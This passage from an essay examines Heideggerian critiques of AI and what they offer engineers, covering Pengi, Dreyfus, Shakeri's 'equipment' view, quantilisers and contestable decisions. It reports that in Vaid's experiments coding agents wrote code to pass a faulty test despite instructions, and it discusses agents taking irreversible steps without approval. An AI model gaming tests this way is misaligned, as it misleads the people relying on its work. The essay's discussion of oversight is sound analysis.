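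Pengi played reasonably well, but Agre later decided that it was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. Like older programs, it had an overhead view of its world. It had no body and so no real location, which meant that anything on the screen might matter at any time. The philosophy was also unnecessary. Chapman writes in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that several researchers independently gave up on planning in 1985, and Agre names others who reached similar designs with less elaborate philosophy. Agre thinks the Pengi paper became popular partly because the American military had begun to want autonomous battlefield robots.

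Agre gave up on a clean break and argued for what he called a critical technical practice. A critic who thinks a project rests on a mistaken idea of human beings should predict what problems the mistake would cause, then look for them in the system. If they appear, researchers can use them to rethink the design. If they don't, the critic should ask whether vague wording or easy tests have hidden them. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis 2025) describes AI on this view as a kind of mathematised philosophy.

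A critic of reward functions could work the same way. If kindness and honesty have no common scale, raters should contradict themselves more often when comparing answers that trade one against the other than when comparing answers that differ only in clarity. For example, they might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Finding many such cycles would give engineers a reason to score kindness and honesty separately. If there were none, the critic would need to explain their absence.

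Dreyfus thought Pengi was not Heideggerian enough. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he judged it by the frame problem, the question of how a system can tell, when something changes, which of the things it knows still hold and which it has to revise. Pengi's programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter. The penguin followed a rule to kick a block that came close, and it learned nothing from the result. The robots of Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, responded to fixed features of a room much as ants do. Dreyfus thought both approaches avoided the frame problem instead of solving it.

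Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits recognise odours, in which learning a new odour changes the brain's response to all the others. But he thought that a program that found things significant the way people do would also need a model of a human body and its needs. He saw no chance of anyone building such a model, though language models have since managed without one.

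In a footnote, Dreyfus considers how the rabbit gets to the carrot once it has smelled it. He proposes adding temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the animal compares the reward it expects now with the reward it expected a moment ago. Leaving out the discount factor, the difference is

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}$$

Here $r$ is any reward received on the way and $V$ is the expected future reward. If the rabbit expects 8, then finds a branch in its path and expects only 3, the difference is $0 + 3 - 8 = -5$. On Dreyfus's account, such a drop prompts the brain to try something else, perhaps dragging the carrot out.

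So the best-known Heideggerian critic of AI included a reward in his own sketch of a Heideggerian system. Shakeri could accept this, because the rabbit's reward stands for food it needs and not for a designer's statement of what people value. But the footnote makes it hard to argue that taking Heidegger seriously requires doing without rewards.

In the Components essay *Building Heideggerian AI*, Andrew Thompson proposes that a Heideggerian system should aim to be a companion that asks good questions, leaves some mystery in the world and keeps the conversation going. Its value to a particular person would emerge over time. To show what the usual tests miss, he asked several chatbots for the tennis player Roger Federer's remark about pen holders. Some said they knew of no such remark, while another usually invented one.

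Thompson's test ranks chatbots, but a developer could also count the invented remarks and train on the score. "Keeps the conversation going" would be a worse target, because a company could meet it by maximising the hours people spend talking to a chatbot, which is what the lonely widower's reward had to prevent.

### AI as equipment

Shakeri advises people to stop thinking of an AI system as a mind in the making and to use it as equipment, like Heidegger's hammer. The person supplies the purpose and runs the risk, and the machine calculates. On this view, a chatbot that states a falsehood is out of calibration rather than lying, and engineers should fix it with better data and checks.

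The hammer is a poor model for a triage system, though, because a nurse who no longer notices the system won't notice when it turns the wrong patients away. Shakeri himself warns that trained networks become infrastructure, which people take for granted despite its consequences. If that is the danger, good equipment should sometimes interrupt its user, for instance by having the nurse record her own judgement before it shows her the ranking.

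He is more definite about irreversible decisions. He argues that someone who can suffer from being wrong should make them, so a human has to stay in the loop however good the machines become. This gives engineers a way to rank designs, because a system that asks before deleting a patient's records is better than one that doesn't. But engineers already had such safeguards for other reasons. Missile crews, for example, need two people to launch a weapon in case one of them is mistaken or mad.

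If the person who decides should have something at stake, as Shakeri's reasoning suggests, then the patient has the best claim to a say, though Shakeri doesn't draw that conclusion. A manager who approves a refusal of treatment is capable of suffering, but the patient is the one who may die. Shakeri writes in one place of a being who can suffer the consequences, which fits both the manager and the patient, and in another of the human who will live with them, which fits only the patient.

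Shakeri proposes that students do an "archaeology of datasets", finding out who collected the data and under what assumptions. A student who did this with arrest data would learn that the numbers depend on where police patrolled. Shakeri takes the idea from the writer Kate Crawford, not from Heidegger.

Shakeri also wants courses to include cases in which optimising was the mistake, such as health care reduced to minimising costs or human worth turned into a risk score. Students should ask what makes these cases wrong even when the system works. One student might object that a score for reoffending is inaccurate, and another that prisoners are entitled to a hearing. Only the second objection would still apply if the score were more accurate, and noticing this difference is probably the most useful thing the course could teach. Shakeri reports no trial of such a course. A teacher could test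 it by giving students the same twenty project proposals before and after the course and comparing which ones they turn down and why.

His last proposal is the releasement that Thomson illustrated with the Amish. For a data scientist, this means treating metrics as tools, keeping some distance from a model's assumptions, and sometimes declining to deploy a system that works. Most of this is about attitude, so Feenberg's dilemma applies again, but releasement could also guide design. Suppose one app for the cleaning robot counts the consecutive days the home has scored above 90 and resets the count if the family switches the robot off, while another app keeps no count. The second app makes the robot easier to switch off, so anyone who values releasement should prefer it. Many people who dislike addictive software would prefer it too, even if they had never heard of releasement.

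### Does this dissolve the alignment problem?

Shakeri thinks that once people treat AI as equipment, the alignment problem disappears, because nobody needs to make a calculator care about human values. This is persuasive for a tool that does one small job while its user watches, as a carpenter watches each blow of a hammer. By late 2026, however, programmers were leaving software agents to work for hours, and an agent could take thousands of steps before anyone looked at the result.

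If an agent takes 2,000 steps overnight and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes more than 33 hours. If the agent asks for approval only before the 1 per cent of steps that might be irreversible, the person has only 20 to check, but somebody has to tell the agent which steps those are. Nobody can unsend an email, yet most emails are harmless, and deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup. Whoever decides which steps need approval is specifying what people care about, and an agent that learns this badly will take some of those steps without asking.

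Agents also depart from their instructions. In Vaid's experiments, many coding agents wrote code to satisfy a faulty test even though he had told them not to. Shakeri would call this a malfunction rather than disobedience, and he may be right, but the engineer has to do the same work either way.

Shakeri wants engineers to replace alignment with a different task, which is to "calibrate the instrument to reliably serve" the person responsible for it. Calibration needs a standard. Someone calibrating a thermometer uses melting ice as the standard and adjusts the thermometer until it reads 0°C in the ice. For an agent that manages a woman's diary, the standard is what she wants. If she asks it to free her Friday afternoon, it could cancel either a sales call or her mother's hospital appointment. Someone has to specify which cancellation is worse, either by telling the agent or by giving it enough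 examples to learn from. If training turns those examples into a score, this is reward specification.

Shakeri can avoid this conclusion for narrow tools. A satnav can find the shortest route without any information about why its owner is travelling. But the more a task depends on what the owner would have wanted, the more of those wants somebody has to put into the system.

The alignment he rejects is the moral education of a nascent mind. Developers who train a reward model on people's ratings don't have to believe that the chatbot has a mind, so he has rejected one picture of the problem without solving the practical difficulty. His proposal has the advantage that the system answers to a named person instead of to the pooled preferences of strangers, but an agent calibrated perfectly to a landlord may serve him at his tenants' expense.

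### Optimising less

Engineers can also limit how hard a system optimises. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design called a quantiliser. It starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human cleaner might take, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent, whereas a maximiser would take the highest-scoring action.

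Suppose ordinary behaviour causes a disaster 1 time in 10,000. Among a million ordinary actions, 100 are then disastrous. The top 1 per cent contains 10,000 actions. At worst, the score is so misleading that all 100 disasters are among them, and the chance of picking one is 100 in 10,000, or 1 in 100. In general, if the quantiliser picks from the top fraction $q$,

$$P(\text{disaster}) \le \frac{P_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{disaster})}{q}$$

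Here the bound is $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$. A maximiser has no such bound, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is a disaster.

If the errors in the scores of the family's 1,000 cleaning routines are normally distributed, this caution lowers the expected true value from about 2.3 for the top-scoring routine to about 1.9 for a random pick from the top ten. If a few errors are enormous, the top ten are worth only about 0.2 on average, so a quantiliser can't make a useless score useful.

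The bound also weakens when an agent makes many choices. If each choice carried a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent choices would be about 63 per cent. Designers could apply the method to a whole night's work instead of each step, but then they would need to know how often an ordinary night ends in disaster.

Taylor worried that a system might optimise an imperfect score too far, and her argument doesn't draw on Heidegger. The critique also gives no reason to prefer her design, the quantiliser. Under claim 3, quantilisers and maximisers are equally cases of enframing, because both rank actions by a number. A strict Heideggerian might even like the quantiliser less, because it starts from what people ordinarily do, which sounds like "the They". The idea of enframing therefore doesn't help an engineer choose between the two designs, even though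 in the example the quantiliser limits the risk of disaster to 1 per cent and the maximiser may make disaster certain.

### Letting people object

Shakeri is more sympathetic to contestability, because he thinks justice may demand something optimisation can't capture. Lawyers also came to support contestability, by thinking about fair procedure. Since 2018, for example, European Union law has let people contest many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan, and ask for a human to intervene.

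The right to appeal does less than it seems to if few people use it. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses 500 applicants. If one in ten appeals and all of them win, 450 wrong refusals remain. The bank could find more of these by having staff review a random sample of refusals. What the reviewers may consider also matters. A reviewer who sees only the score will nearly always confirm it, but one who can hear that an applicant missed payments while in hospital may notice something the score leaves out. Shakeri's reasoning clearly supports the second kind of review, so here the critique does give a reason to choose one design over the other, although a judge would make the same choice.

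He also approves of participatory design, which Scandinavian trade unions developed in the 1970s to gain a say in the computers employers were bringing into workplaces. Some researchers who worked with the unions later drew on Heidegger, but the unions had started from a dispute about power.

In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg offers an answer of this kind to the problem he found in Heidegger. He argues that managers who need not consult workers or neighbours tend to choose designs that leave out those people's interests. Under public pressure, experts can translate the missing interests into technical requirements. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their contaminated tap water, and a scientist who tested it told them it contained lead. Feenberg also cites the electric car, which combines demands from environmentalists and commuters that had seemed opposed.

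Feenberg's proposal gives designers the criterion he found lacking in Heidegger, which is to ask whom the present design ignores. He admits that the public can be wrong, as opponents of vaccination are, and he wants people to challenge experts without rejecting science. But his proposal still ends in a technical specification. He wants more people to help write it, whereas claim 3 implies that a better specification changes nothing fundamental.

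The option that fits the critique best is not to automate a decision at all. Shakeri says that data scientists should recognise when not to deploy a system even if it would work. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in 1976 that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, including some of the work of judges and psychiatrists. He thought such work called for respect, understanding and wisdom, so his case did not depend on enframing either.

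Both men leave a hard comparison to the people who take their advice. A hospital that switches off its triage algorithm still has to choose which of twelve patients get its ten beds. Before switching it off, the hospital should find out how its consultants would choose, how often they would be wrong, and whether a patient they turned away could appeal.
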